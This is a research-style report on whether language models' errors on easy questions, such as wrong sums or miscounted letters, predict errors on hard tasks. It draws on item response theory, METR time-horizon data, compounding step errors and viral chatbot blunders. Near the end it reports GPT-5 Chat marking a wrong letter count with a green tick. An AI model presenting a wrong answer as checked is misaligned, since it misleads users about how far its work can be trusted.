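# Whether language models' failures on easy questions predict their failures on hard ones

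## What it means for an easy failure to predict a hard one

A large language model may solve a problem that defeats most specialists and then miss a question that nearly any adult could answer. Researchers disagree about how much such a mistake reveals about the model's performance on harder questions. Some see it as a warning, some think it reveals very little, and some conclude that the model's answers need checking even on the simplest questions.

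The introduction to *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with addition. Early models failed at sums like 20 + 183, and nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, so people began to trust them with arithmetic. Then a user types "Add 3913 and 92" and gets a wrong answer. The same model may get it right if the user types "3913 + 92 =" or just asks again, since many models choose their words partly at random. This example is an illustration, not a measured result. If the user had also asked this model to look for a bug in a program and to summarise a contract, should the wrong sum lower their confidence in that work?

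The model fails to add 3913 and 92 but can add 50-digit numbers. A person who cannot add 3913 and 92 cannot add 50-digit numbers either, and that failure should probably make the user hesitate to give them the contract. Since the same inference is wrong for the model even within arithmetic, the user needs a separate reason to think it holds for contracts.

### Easy for whom

An item is a single question or task on which a model is scored right or wrong. Its human difficulty is how likely people are to fail it, and its model difficulty is how likely language models are to fail it. An easy failure is a model's wrong answer to an item of low human difficulty, though the item may still be hard for models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme case from word puzzles, in which human solvers found the word "loll"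 83.4% of the time and the models missed it 98.3% of the time.

The most direct way to measure how hard a question is for people is to have people answer it. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) uses Japanese quiz questions with known rates of correct human answers. On one of them, 67% of people correctly answered "lantern", while a model answered "torch". Testing takes many people and many hours, and the resulting scale can be coarse. For example, *The Shared Word* (2026) grades Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct, which gives only four levels.

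It takes less work to ask people how hard they expect a question to be. Zhou and colleagues scored items from 0 to 100 by the percentage of average people their participants would expect to fail. Unscrambling "efe" into a word scores about 18, and adding 24427 and 7120 scores about 35. Most of the participants were not experts, which raises the scores on specialised subjects.

Collecting people's expectations of difficulty for thousands of items one at a time is impractical, so researchers use proxies, which are features of an item that tend to go with difficulty. For addition, Zhou and colleagues count the carries. This proxy works adequately on average but gives odd results in some cases. For example, 3913 + 92 needs two carries and 24427 + 7120 needs only one, so the proxy ranks the shorter sum as harder. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues,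 2025) lists other common proxies, including the length of the question or answer, the number of reasoning steps, school grade and expert ratings.

Some of the best-known measurements of AI progress use the time people take to solve a task as a proxy for its difficulty. METR, a research non-profit, times skilled professionals on software tasks and treats the tasks that take them longer as harder, a method it set out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) does the same with mathematical problems. Solving time is an imperfect measure of how often people fail, since a task can be long and tedious without many people getting it wrong.

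Researchers estimate how hard a question is for models from the models' own answers. Kordi and colleagues used recorded results from more than 4,000 models on each of six sets of questions. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) distinguishes a single model's expected success rate over repeated attempts from whether it answers correctly under one fixed method of producing an answer. This distinction matters for the user with the wrong sum, who has seen one attempt and cannot tell a chance error from a lasting gap in the model's ability.

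On software tasks, standing gaps seem to be common. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and their chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length.

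### One scale of ability

To say what an easy failure should lead anyone to expect, one needs some account of how success depends on difficulty. The usual starting point is item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It takes a table of right and wrong answers and estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together. That way a student who happened to get a hard set of questions does not look weak merely for that reason. In the simplest version,

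$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%. The chance is 88% when ability is two units higher than difficulty and 12% when it is two units lower. The formula is based on the assumption that the chance of success rises with one general ability and falls with the question's difficulty. We call this assumption the ability model.

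If a model gets 50-digit sums right half the time, and four-digit sums lie six units lower on the scale, the formula predicts that it will fail about one four-digit sum in 400. A user who sees such a failure on the first try should suspect that the model's ability is lower than they thought, and so expect more failures on everything else the scale covers.

That last step requires a single scale. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, point out that under the simple formula, the abler of two models has the better chance on every item. This remains true when a second parameter lets some items separate strong from weak models more sharply than others. Real models violate this pattern. Luo and colleagues compare two models whose totals differ by seven right answers out of 5,761, and find that one did better on questions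 about the order of adjectives and the other on logical deduction.

### Steep curves and flat curves

If a model's accuracy is plotted against question difficulty on a scale from 0 to 100, one model's line might stay at 100% up to difficulty 60 and then drop to zero, while another's slopes from 70% on the easiest items to 50% on the hardest. Both models score 60% overall if the items are spread evenly over the scale. The model with the steep drop fails only items above 60, while the one with the flatter line fails some items at every difficulty.

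If two models have the same average score, the one that fails more easy questions must do better on the hard ones, because both make the same number of errors overall. This runs against the intuition from human arithmetic, where we expect someone who fails easy problems to fail hard ones too.

The simplest item response formula cannot describe such a pair, because it gives every model a curve of the same shape and only slides it left or right. METR's original method therefore adds a slope for each model:

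$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a task takes people, *h* is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time (its 50% time horizon), and β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, METR's statement on the forum LessWrong about Anthropic's late-2025 model, reports the longest 50% horizon METR had published at the time. The task length at which the model succeeded 80% of the time was only 27 minutes, compared with 32 for OpenAI's older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR attributed the gap between Opus's 50% and 80% figures to a flatter curve. In the formula, those two figures imply a failure rate of about 3.5% on tasks that take a person one minute.

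Because the slope is fitted, a failure on an easy task can raise the estimate of how a model does on hard ones. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), an analyst changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. The estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. With no easy failures to fit, the curve became steeper and predicted less success on long tasks.

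Whether an easy failure counts for or against Opus 4.6 on hard tasks depends partly on the choice to give each model its own slope, so that result should not be read as a discovery about the model. The analyst also fitted a version in which all models share one slope. In that version, an easy failure can only lower the estimated ability, and with it the expected success on tasks of every length. Of the methods compared, the shared-slope version best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, so what evidence there is favours it.

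A flat curve may also reflect the time scale more than the model. If tasks that take people equally long differ widely in difficulty for models, then at each length there will be some tasks the model always solves and some it always fails. Its average success rate will then fall gently with length, even if the model is perfectly consistent when tasks are ranked by their difficulty for it. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an item response reanalysis, finds this wide variation. The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Nguyen and Fithian find that estimated model difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so by that estimate it is not very surprising for a model to fail a 3-minute task and solve a 25-minute one.

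### Difficulty concordance

Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a model succeeds on everything up to some level of human difficulty and fails only above it. The measure comes from Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, who call it generality. It captures how close the success curve comes to a single downward step. Let *C* be the area under the curve, and *M* the same area with each point weighted by its difficulty. The spread of the curve is

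$$S = \sqrt{2M - C^2}$$

and generality is 1/*S*. A perfect step has a spread of zero.

The spread distinguishes the two imaginary models, which both have *C* = 60. The steep one has a spread of 0, and the flat one has a spread of about 45. A model that got 60% at every level of difficulty would have a spread of about 49, so by this measure the flat model's accuracy is nearly independent of difficulty.

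A rank correlation between difficulty and success can be strong even when success barely changes. Zhou and colleagues sort items into 30 bins by human difficulty and compute the rank correlation between a bin's difficulty and the model's success in it. For the flat model, that correlation would be as strong as possible, because each bin has slightly more errors than the one before. It would be just as strong if success fell only from 61% to 59%. A high correlation means that errors grow more common as items get harder, but not that there is a safe operating range, a stretch of difficulty in which errors are so rare that answers need no checking. Zhou and colleagues report high correlations and no safe operating range for the models they tested.

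Perfect concordance between difficulty and failure would make this report's question trivial. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that an agent whose success falls in a perfect step as difficulty rises solves every task easier than one it has solved. It follows that if such an agent fails an easy item, it also fails everything harder. The model that adds 50-digit numbers but misses 3913 + 92 is plainly not such an agent, but how far it departs from one is still an open question.

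### Three questions under one name

"Does an easy failure predict a hard one?" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

The question can be about two versions of the same problem, such as whether a model that fails a four-digit sum is more likely to fail a 50-digit sum worded the same way. The subject and phrasing stay the same while the difficulty changes. There is often a mechanical reason to expect a link. In this case, the long sum consists of the same column-by-column steps as the short one.

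The question can be about one model across different problems, which is what the user with the contract wants to know. The answer may well depend on whether the hard tasks are in the same field as the easy ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an invented example of two agents that both score 62.5% on 24 items. One does well on easy items and much worse on harder ones. The other makes errors at every difficulty level and fails every item in one of the four subject areas. For the second agent, failing an easy item in that area is strong evidence that it will fail hard items there, but poor evidence of how it will do in the other three areas.

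The question can also be about whether models that fail more often on easy tasks are also worse at hard ones, which matters to someone choosing which model to buy. This could be true across a large collection of models simply because newer and larger ones tend to do better on both easy and hard tasks, but that wouldn't help someone who has only one model decide which of its answers to doubt. It can also be false for a particular pair. Between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model with the longer 50% horizon had the shorter 80% horizon.

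For any of these questions, the strength of the evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed failure if the model is weak on the hard tasks divided by its probability if the model is strong on them. If weak models miss a given sum 4% of the time and strong models miss it 2% of the time, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means the failure is no evidence either way about the hard tasks, even if it looks foolish. The ratio can also fall below 1, as with the steep and flat models above, where only the model that is good at hard items ever misses an easy item.

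## The view that an easy failure is a warning about hard tasks

There are two arguments for treating an easy failure as a warning. The first is that a model that misses something easy is probably weaker than it seemed, and a weaker model will do worse on hard tasks too. The second is that long, hard tasks contain many simple steps, so a model that sometimes gets simple steps wrong will sometimes fail the whole task.

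### What an easy failure shows about ability

Suppose a user doesn't yet know whether a model is strong or weak. A strong model would solve 99% of easy items and 80% of hard ones, and a weak model would solve 80% of easy items and 20% of hard ones. If the user thinks the two are equally likely, they should expect the model to solve half of the hard items. A single observation changes that expectation as follows.

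| What the user sees | Chance that the model is strong | Expected success on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| Failure on an easy item | 5% | 23% |
| Failure on a hard item | 20% | 32% |
| Success on an easy item | 55% | 53% |
| Success on a hard item | 80% | 68% |

An easy failure is stronger evidence that a model is weak than a hard failure is, because strong models almost never fail easy items. Weak models fail easy items 20% of the time and strong models 1% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 20. For hard items, the failure rates are 80% and 20%, a ratio of 4.

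The general rule behind this is the monotone likelihood ratio property. The economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, make it part of their definition of the ability model. For failures, it amounts to

$$\frac{P(\text{fail easy item} \mid \text{weak})}{P(\text{fail easy item} \mid \text{strong})} \;\geq\; \frac{P(\text{fail hard item} \mid \text{weak})}{P(\text{fail hard item} \mid \text{strong})}$$

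The February 2025 version of their paper prints this inequality reversed, which contradicts its prediction that easy failures lower expectations more.

In the simplest item response formula, the ratio of the weaker model's failure rate to the stronger model's is largest on easy items. If the models' abilities differ by three units, the ratio is close to 20 for very easy items and about 1.9 for an item that the stronger model solves half the time. It approaches 1 for items that neither model can solve.

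Dreyfuss and Raux describe this reasoning as the way people judge performance, without recommending it for AI, and their experiments suggest that people do apply it to ChatGPT. The reasoning works for people taking a mathematics test, but it can mislead when the items that are easy for people are not the ones that are easy for the model. The 2023 version of ChatGPT that they tested got 82% of 414 school mathematics problems right and failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty. For a model like that, failing a problem most people solve is no worse a sign than failing one most people get wrong.

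Random slips also weaken the argument. Suppose the strong and weak models both slip on 2% of items at every difficulty, and that without slips the strong model would fail a very easy item 0.1% of the time and the weak one 2%. The ratio of their failure rates on that item is 20 without slips and about 1.9 with them, which is lower than the 3.7 for a hard item. The failures that look silliest would then be among the least informative, because most of them would be slips that any model makes.

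How much the failure should matter also depends on what else the user has seen the model do. If the model in the example had already solved eight of ten hard items, the odds that it was strong would be about 4,000 to 1. An easy failure would cut them to about 200 to 1 and leave expected success on hard items just under 80%. The ability argument is therefore strongest for a user who has no track record to go on, or who can't tell whether the model's hard answers were right, such as someone who asks for a contract summary because they can't follow the contract.

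### Small error rates in long tasks

The second argument, which doesn't assume a general ability, is that small error rates compound over long tasks. If a job has 100 steps and any wrong step spoils the result, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the job about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete it about 90% of the time. A user who tried 20 such steps on each model would probably see no errors from either, so a difference that is hard to see on short questions can determine whether a model is usable for long tasks.

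Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. If *p* is the chance of getting a step right, the longest job that the model completes with probability *s* has

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. The formula rests on two assumptions: the error rate stays the same throughout the job, and the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues note that the AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 slide deck, which includes a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes its text piece by piece, each piece depending on what came before.) They themselves stress the hopeful side of the same formula, which is that a small gain in accuracy per step buys a large gain in the length of job a model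 can finish.

Under this argument, one easy failure can lower a user's expectations a lot. Suppose the user thinks the error rate per step is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%, and so expects a 100-step job to succeed about 64% of the time. A failure on the first step they try is ten times as likely at the higher rate, so after seeing one they should expect success about 42% of the time. This holds only if the failed question resembles the steps of the job.

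Sinha and colleagues measured how well models carry out simple steps by removing everything else that could make a task hard. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or knowledge from training. All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time, yet even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per step to produce that result, far higher than the error rate on the first step.

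### Errors that lead to more errors

Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text the model had to read. To test whether the model's own mistakes also contributed, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of its earlier answers to include a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even if that total was already wrong, so the measure captured only new errors. The more wrong answers they put into the record, the more new errors the models made. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but still got worse when it did.

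The effect disappeared when Sinha and colleagues switched on the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, in which a model writes out a long working before it answers, as it has been trained to do. With reasoning on, the models stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because their workings did not refer back to the earlier answers. Reasoning models could also do much more in a single turn. The researchers looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. It was 2,176 words for OpenAI's GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean roughly one mistake in 10,000 steps. That rate is far too low to explain why a model would miss an easy question in ordinary use, so a miss by a model this reliable probably comes from some other kind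 of step.

Results from 2026 make it doubtful that reasoning has solved the problem in general. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) put wrong answers into the conversation before asking GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the same problem. Performance fell by 38% on spatial reasoning problems and 40% on coding problems, often because the models repeated the wrong answer. Gemini could reason first, up to a limit. This test differs from Sinha and colleagues' running total because the wrong answers are to the same question the model is asked. It resembles a long debugging session in which a model keeps returning to a fix that failed.

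An error can also ruin a task without making the model any more error-prone. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, process 400 records in a row and number each one. It made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the number in one of the model's earlier answers, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. Each new step correctly followed the previous one, but every number after the change was wrong. When Serval put the right count in front of each later record, the model returned to it within two steps.

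The same experiments show why a model that succeeds on an easy question may still fail on a long task. With irrelevant text inserted before each record, the model that had never miscounted now miscounted in every run. Its accuracy at adding two numbers in the current record changed much less.

Inherited errors are also common in more realistic work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests models on long data analyses in which later questions build on earlier results. Failures specific to long tasks made up 52% of GPT-5.4's errors and as much as 69% of another model's. The largest group was answers that would have been right if an earlier result had been right. This supports the component argument better than a drop in success on longer tasks does, because longer tasks may also have harder steps. That doubt applies to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of computer use in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed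 20–24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes, and no model completed more than 10% of those lasting 137 to 163 minutes. It also applies to *ExeWorldBench* (2026), in which models write code for 3D scenes. GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences, though the drop was smaller when it was run through OpenAI's coding tool.

### Whether models catch their own mistakes

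One objection is that a model may notice a wrong step and correct it before it ruins the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple calculation. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of making an error at each step, and each uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming fatal. Only about 10% of runs survive 100 steps without correction, compared with about 60% if the model has a 25% chance per step of repairing an error. These rates are invented, but the calculation shows that the repair rate can matter as much as the error rate.

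Reasoning models try to correct themselves more often than other models do, in roughly 21–55% of responses compared with 3–15%, according to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026). Whether they succeed seems to depend heavily on whether something outside the model points out the error. In *CCTU* (2026), a program gave models detailed feedback on which rule they had broken when using a tool. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 65% of its violations and OpenAI's older o3 fixed 19%. Sinha and colleagues gave their models no such feedback and only told them to recheck the total at each turn. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and they sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

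Wang and colleagues also had an AI model read the records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, these figures don't show how often agents catch a mistake and go on to succeed, but they do show that having the evidence in view is often not enough to prevent failure. Long tasks may make this worse, since *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that reasoning models start fewer checks of their own work when the surrounding text is long, and that those checks help less.

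On some tasks, though, allowing more steps helps. *Odysseys* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on long web tasks. The model completed 44.5% of them perfectly with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200. If each extra step were mainly another chance to make a fatal mistake, doubling the limit would have helped much less.

The objection holds when errors are obvious and the model can undo them. If a program crashes, for example, the model can try again. But a misread date in a contract summary produces no error message, and the model can't take back an email it has sent. The simple compounding calculation is more accurate for tasks like these.

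### Tools and irrelevant failures

A model with a calculator doesn't need to be good at addition. If the model uses it, the user who saw 3913 + 92 go wrong can set aside most of the worry about arithmetic, though the model still has to enter the right numbers.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested this by having a reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, compute MD5, a standard way of turning a text into a fixed-length code, through 196 tool calls. The tools did all the arithmetic without error, and the model only had to call them in order and carry four numbers from one call to the next. Of the 34 runs that produced an answer, 21 (62%) were exactly right, whereas an error rate of 1% per step would predict only 14%. Pai and Xian conclude that such models can carry out long, exact procedures. However, another 71 runs never produced an answer, some because the model went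 in circles or stopped early and some because the researchers cut them short. Every wrong answer came from a mistake the model made between calls, most often putting the four numbers in the wrong order.

The other objection is that many easy questions have nothing to do with the hard task. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed a business school course in operations management but couldn't count the r's in "strawberry". Planning a factory's inventory doesn't require counting letters, so the component argument doesn't apply. The ability argument could apply only if the two tasks drew on the same ability, which the example gives little reason to believe. Letter counting does matter if the hard task is to write a crossword or to check that a product code has the right length.

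Other easy failures involve something that most hard tasks require. In the "Alice in Wonderland" problems, models lose track of how many sisters Alice's brother has, and a model that does this might also confuse the parties to a contract. The wrong sum is relevant to fewer hard tasks because fewer of them require addition. It doesn't affect a summary of the contract's confidentiality clause, but if the user also wants the total of the payment schedule, the model will have to do the same kind of addition it just got wrong.

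## The view that an easy failure says little about hard tasks

A wrong answer to an easy question may reveal very little about how a model does on hard ones. The question may be hard for models even though people find it easy, or strong models may miss it about as often as weak ones. If the user saw the failure only in a screenshot, people may have shared it because it was funny, so it is poor evidence of how often the model makes such mistakes.

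Researchers who defend this view don't usually call easy failures worthless as evidence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, conclude that a model's successes and failures are both "defeasible evidence", meaning that further facts can overturn what they seem to show. They object that researchers question whether a model that passes a test really has the ability, but tend to assume that a model that fails lacks it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point and lists prompt format and the length of the surrounding text among the things that can affect a model's performance.

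### Questions that are easy only for people

Dreyfuss and Raux point out that the ability model requires the same order of difficulty for every test-taker, and that it is still largely an open question whether AI systems have such an order.

Most people found the word "loll" in a puzzle, but models missed it 98.3% of the time. Suppose strong models miss it 97% of the time and weak ones 99.6%. For the user in the earlier example, who expected the model to solve half of the hard items, a miss would lower that figure to 49.6%, while a success would raise it to 73%. The word is hard for models, so missing it is much weaker evidence about their ability than finding it.

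In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 models averaged 100% on addition but struggled with visual-search tasks that demand less of people, such as counting zeros. A model that gets 3913 + 92 wrong has therefore probably failed a task that is easy for models as well as for people, and the ability argument is strongest for such failures.

Some questions meant to test one skill also require another that people barely notice using. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles, in which the solver sees one string of letters change and has to change another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models do badly unless they can run a program.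 If that is right, the failure is weak evidence that models will fail at hard analogies that need no counting.

If a contract refers to its clauses by position, a model that miscounts positions may still get the summary wrong, however well it reasons.

### Failures that strong and weak models share

A trap question is an easy item whose wording suggests a familiar but wrong answer. If strong and weak models both fail a particular trap question 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1, so after a failure the user should still expect the model to solve half of the hard items. The table shows how the user's expectation after a failure depends on the two failure rates.

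| Strong models fail | Weak models fail | Likelihood ratio | Expected success on hard items after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 20 | 23% |
| 20% | 40% | 2 | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 1 | 50% |
| 40% | 20% | 0.5 | 60% |

The first row is the ordinary easy item from the ability argument. The last row is a trick question that strong models get wrong more often than weak ones, perhaps because they have learned the familiar answer better.

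A well-known trap question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, reports that Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini all recommended walking. Jo then tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the question under several conditions, 20 times each. The model failed every time when given only the question. It succeeded 85% of the time when instructions made it set out the situation and the task before answering, but only 30% of the time when they instead supplied facts about the user's car and where it was parked. So the model could solve the problem, and most of its failures came from how it approached the question. This is a small study of one model, but it fits the idea of a local cause.

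The product around a model may also cause a failure on an easy question. In August 2025 the sociologist Kieran Healy posted a conversation in which GPT-5 repeatedly answered that "blueberry" has three b's (Healy 2025). ChatGPT was then using a router, which sent some questions to a reasoning model and others to a smaller model, so the model that failed an easy question may not have been the one that would get a hard task.

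The router did not explain this error. Max Woolf, who blogs as minimaxir (2025), put the question directly to GPT-5 Chat, one version of the model, and it was still often wrong. He also tested nine other models, and most of the models counted the b's correctly every time. Many people had blamed the error on how language models read text, in chunks of several letters, which would affect all of them. A cause that seems to apply to every model may therefore still leave large differences between them, and the user can't assume a ratio of 1 without checking.

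*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trained a model to write questions about images that other models would get wrong. Models of every size tested failed on some kinds of question, but larger models could answer other kinds. If size is a fair stand-in for strength, only the kinds that larger models could answer help to tell strong models from weak ones. But which kinds those were depended on how hard the questions were. Larger models could answer questions about recognising parts of a screen when a small model wrote them, but models of every size failed when a larger model wrote them.

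Even when the ratio is 1, strong and weak models may both be worse at the hard tasks than the user thought. Suppose a third of the user's hard tasks contain an unstated requirement, like the need to bring the car, and every model overlooks such a requirement 30% of the time. If the user's estimates ignored this, the expected success rate for a model of unknown strength should fall from 50% to 45%. The shared-cause argument therefore works only if the cause is absent from the hard tasks, just as most contracts don't involve counting letters.

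### Why famous blunders say little about error rates

Most people have heard of far more absurd chatbot answers than they have received themselves. A chatbot that answers a billion questions a day and gives one absurd answer per million would produce a thousand absurd answers daily, enough for people to keep posting new ones on social media. That volume is realistic, since United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day.

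If *n* is the number of answers a day, *r* the rate of absurd ones and *q* the chance that an absurd answer spreads widely, the chance that at least one spreads on a given day is

$$P = 1 - (1 - rq)^n \approx 1 - e^{-nrq}$$

Suppose *q* is 1%. If a chatbot gives one absurd answer per million, *P* is over 99.99%. If it gives one per thousand, *P* is practically 100%, even though absurd answers are a thousand times as common. The likelihood ratio between the two rates is 1, so a widely shared example gives no reason to prefer one to the other. It is evidence against a rate of one per billion, at which an example would spread on only about 1% of days. The example therefore proves that such errors exist but is almost no help in estimating how common they are.

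Some examples of easy failures may also be fake. In 2024, Google Search began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, to everyone in the US, and users soon shared screenshots of ridiculous ones. In a reply titled *AI Overviews*, Google said that many of the screenshots were fake and that some searches seemed designed to produce errors. It admitted that others were real, including an answer to "How many rocks should I eat?", a question it said practically nobody had asked before.

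Measuring the error rate requires choosing questions without knowing how the model will answer them, then counting the errors. Google said that fewer than one in 7 million distinct queries with an AI Overview led to a violation of its content policies, but an answer can be absurd without violating a content policy. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) reports that the AI startup Oumi, working for the New York Times, checked 4,326 searches and found that 15% of the answers were wrong in October 2025 and 9% in February 2026. Google objected that the questions did not reflect what people search for and that some of the reference answers were wrong. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that the test includes only questions that at least one AI model had failed, which raises the error rate.

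Google's figure and Oumi's later one differ by a factor of more than 600,000, and neither measures how often the system gives an absurd answer to an ordinary easy question. A reader can't tell from a screenshot where the true rate lies between the two.

Critics can reduce this problem by publishing a model's successes along with its failures. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, report that their critical article of 2020 drew on 157 tests, of which the model passed 71, failed 70 and gave flawed answers to 16. A failure rate of 45% is much more informative than a few bad answers, though it applies only to the kinds of questions the two critics chose.

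None of this excuses a blunder that users meet in their own ordinary work. If a user asks one everyday question and gets an absurd answer, that result is a thousand times as likely at an error rate of one per thousand as at one per million. A screenshot of the same answer would be equally likely to reach them at either rate. A user who typed 3913 + 92 because they needed the total has the first kind of evidence. Someone who typed it because they had read that models get it wrong has evidence closer to the screenshot, as does someone who has asked 10,000 questions and remembers only the worst answer.

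### What happens after a failure becomes famous

Developers can train a model on a publicised question without fixing whatever caused the failure. If they do, the question is no longer a useful test, because strong and weak models will both pass it.

Critics suspected early on that OpenAI was correcting individual failures. In January 2022 the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed and got four contradictory answers. He later repeated his failed questions to see whether OpenAI's human labelers had "done their job" (Mind Matters, 2022). On March 18 the model twice gave the same sensible warning, according to an extract in *A skeptical eye on OpenAI and GPT-3* (2022). Either a targeted correction or a better model could explain the change. Marcus recounts in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that a later version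 of GPT-3 also gave unambiguously right answers on four of six failures that he and Davis had published.

A better test is to change the famous question slightly. Woolf asked ten models 100 times each how many r's are in "strawberry", and all but Gemini 2.5 Flash were right every time. GPT-5 Chat, one of the nine with a perfect score, often failed on "blueberry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 failing variations of the strawberry question in November 2025, though its examples are a selection from attempts to make the models fail. In April 2026 ChatGPT's official account announced that the chatbot could now count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) describes a reporter testing GPT-5.5, which got "strawberry" right but then counted only two r's in "cranberry".

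This pattern suggests that the models learned the famous answer separately from the skill, but it doesn't show that anyone deliberately taught it to them. A model could pick up the answer from the many web discussions of the strawberry question. When the TechRadar reporter asked about the car wash, Grok's reply was correct and included a remark that the question had become a popular test. If developers did patch the strawberry question, the patch didn't work everywhere. Dataconomy (2025) reported that ChatGPT was still answering "two" after the release of GPT-5.2 that December, months after Woolf's near-perfect results.

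Google denies fixing searches one by one and says it made more than a dozen general improvements after the 2024 screenshots. But Heise's *Too much glue on the pizza and gasoline in the spaghetti* reported, citing The Verge, that the company was apparently deleting the embarrassing results by hand. According to Fortune (2024), the advice to put glue on pizza still appeared at times in June. Fortune also cites an estimate that the share of searches with AI Overviews had fallen from 84% to 15%. Google disputes that estimate, but if it is roughly right, some blunders disappeared because the system was answering fewer questions.

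When a model stops making an easy mistake, users learn as little about how it will do on hard tasks as they did from the mistake itself. The model may now count the r's in "strawberry" correctly but still have the weakness that caused the error. Even if it miscounts the r's in "cranberry", it may be excellent at summarising contracts.

### The calculator

A calculator can't read a sentence or recognise a face, as a small child can, but people don't trust its arithmetic any less for that. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that people can rely on a tool that doesn't resemble a person. The paper distinguishes between whether a tool's abilities match users' expectations and how certain users are about its limits, and a calculator does well on both.

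A language model's limits are harder to recognise than a calculator's. People know before they pick up a calculator that it can't summarise a contract, and they have no way to enter one. A language model responds to almost any request, and its wrong answers often look much like its right ones. For example, when GPT-5 Chat wrongly counted three b's in "blueberry", it sometimes put a green tick beside the answer.

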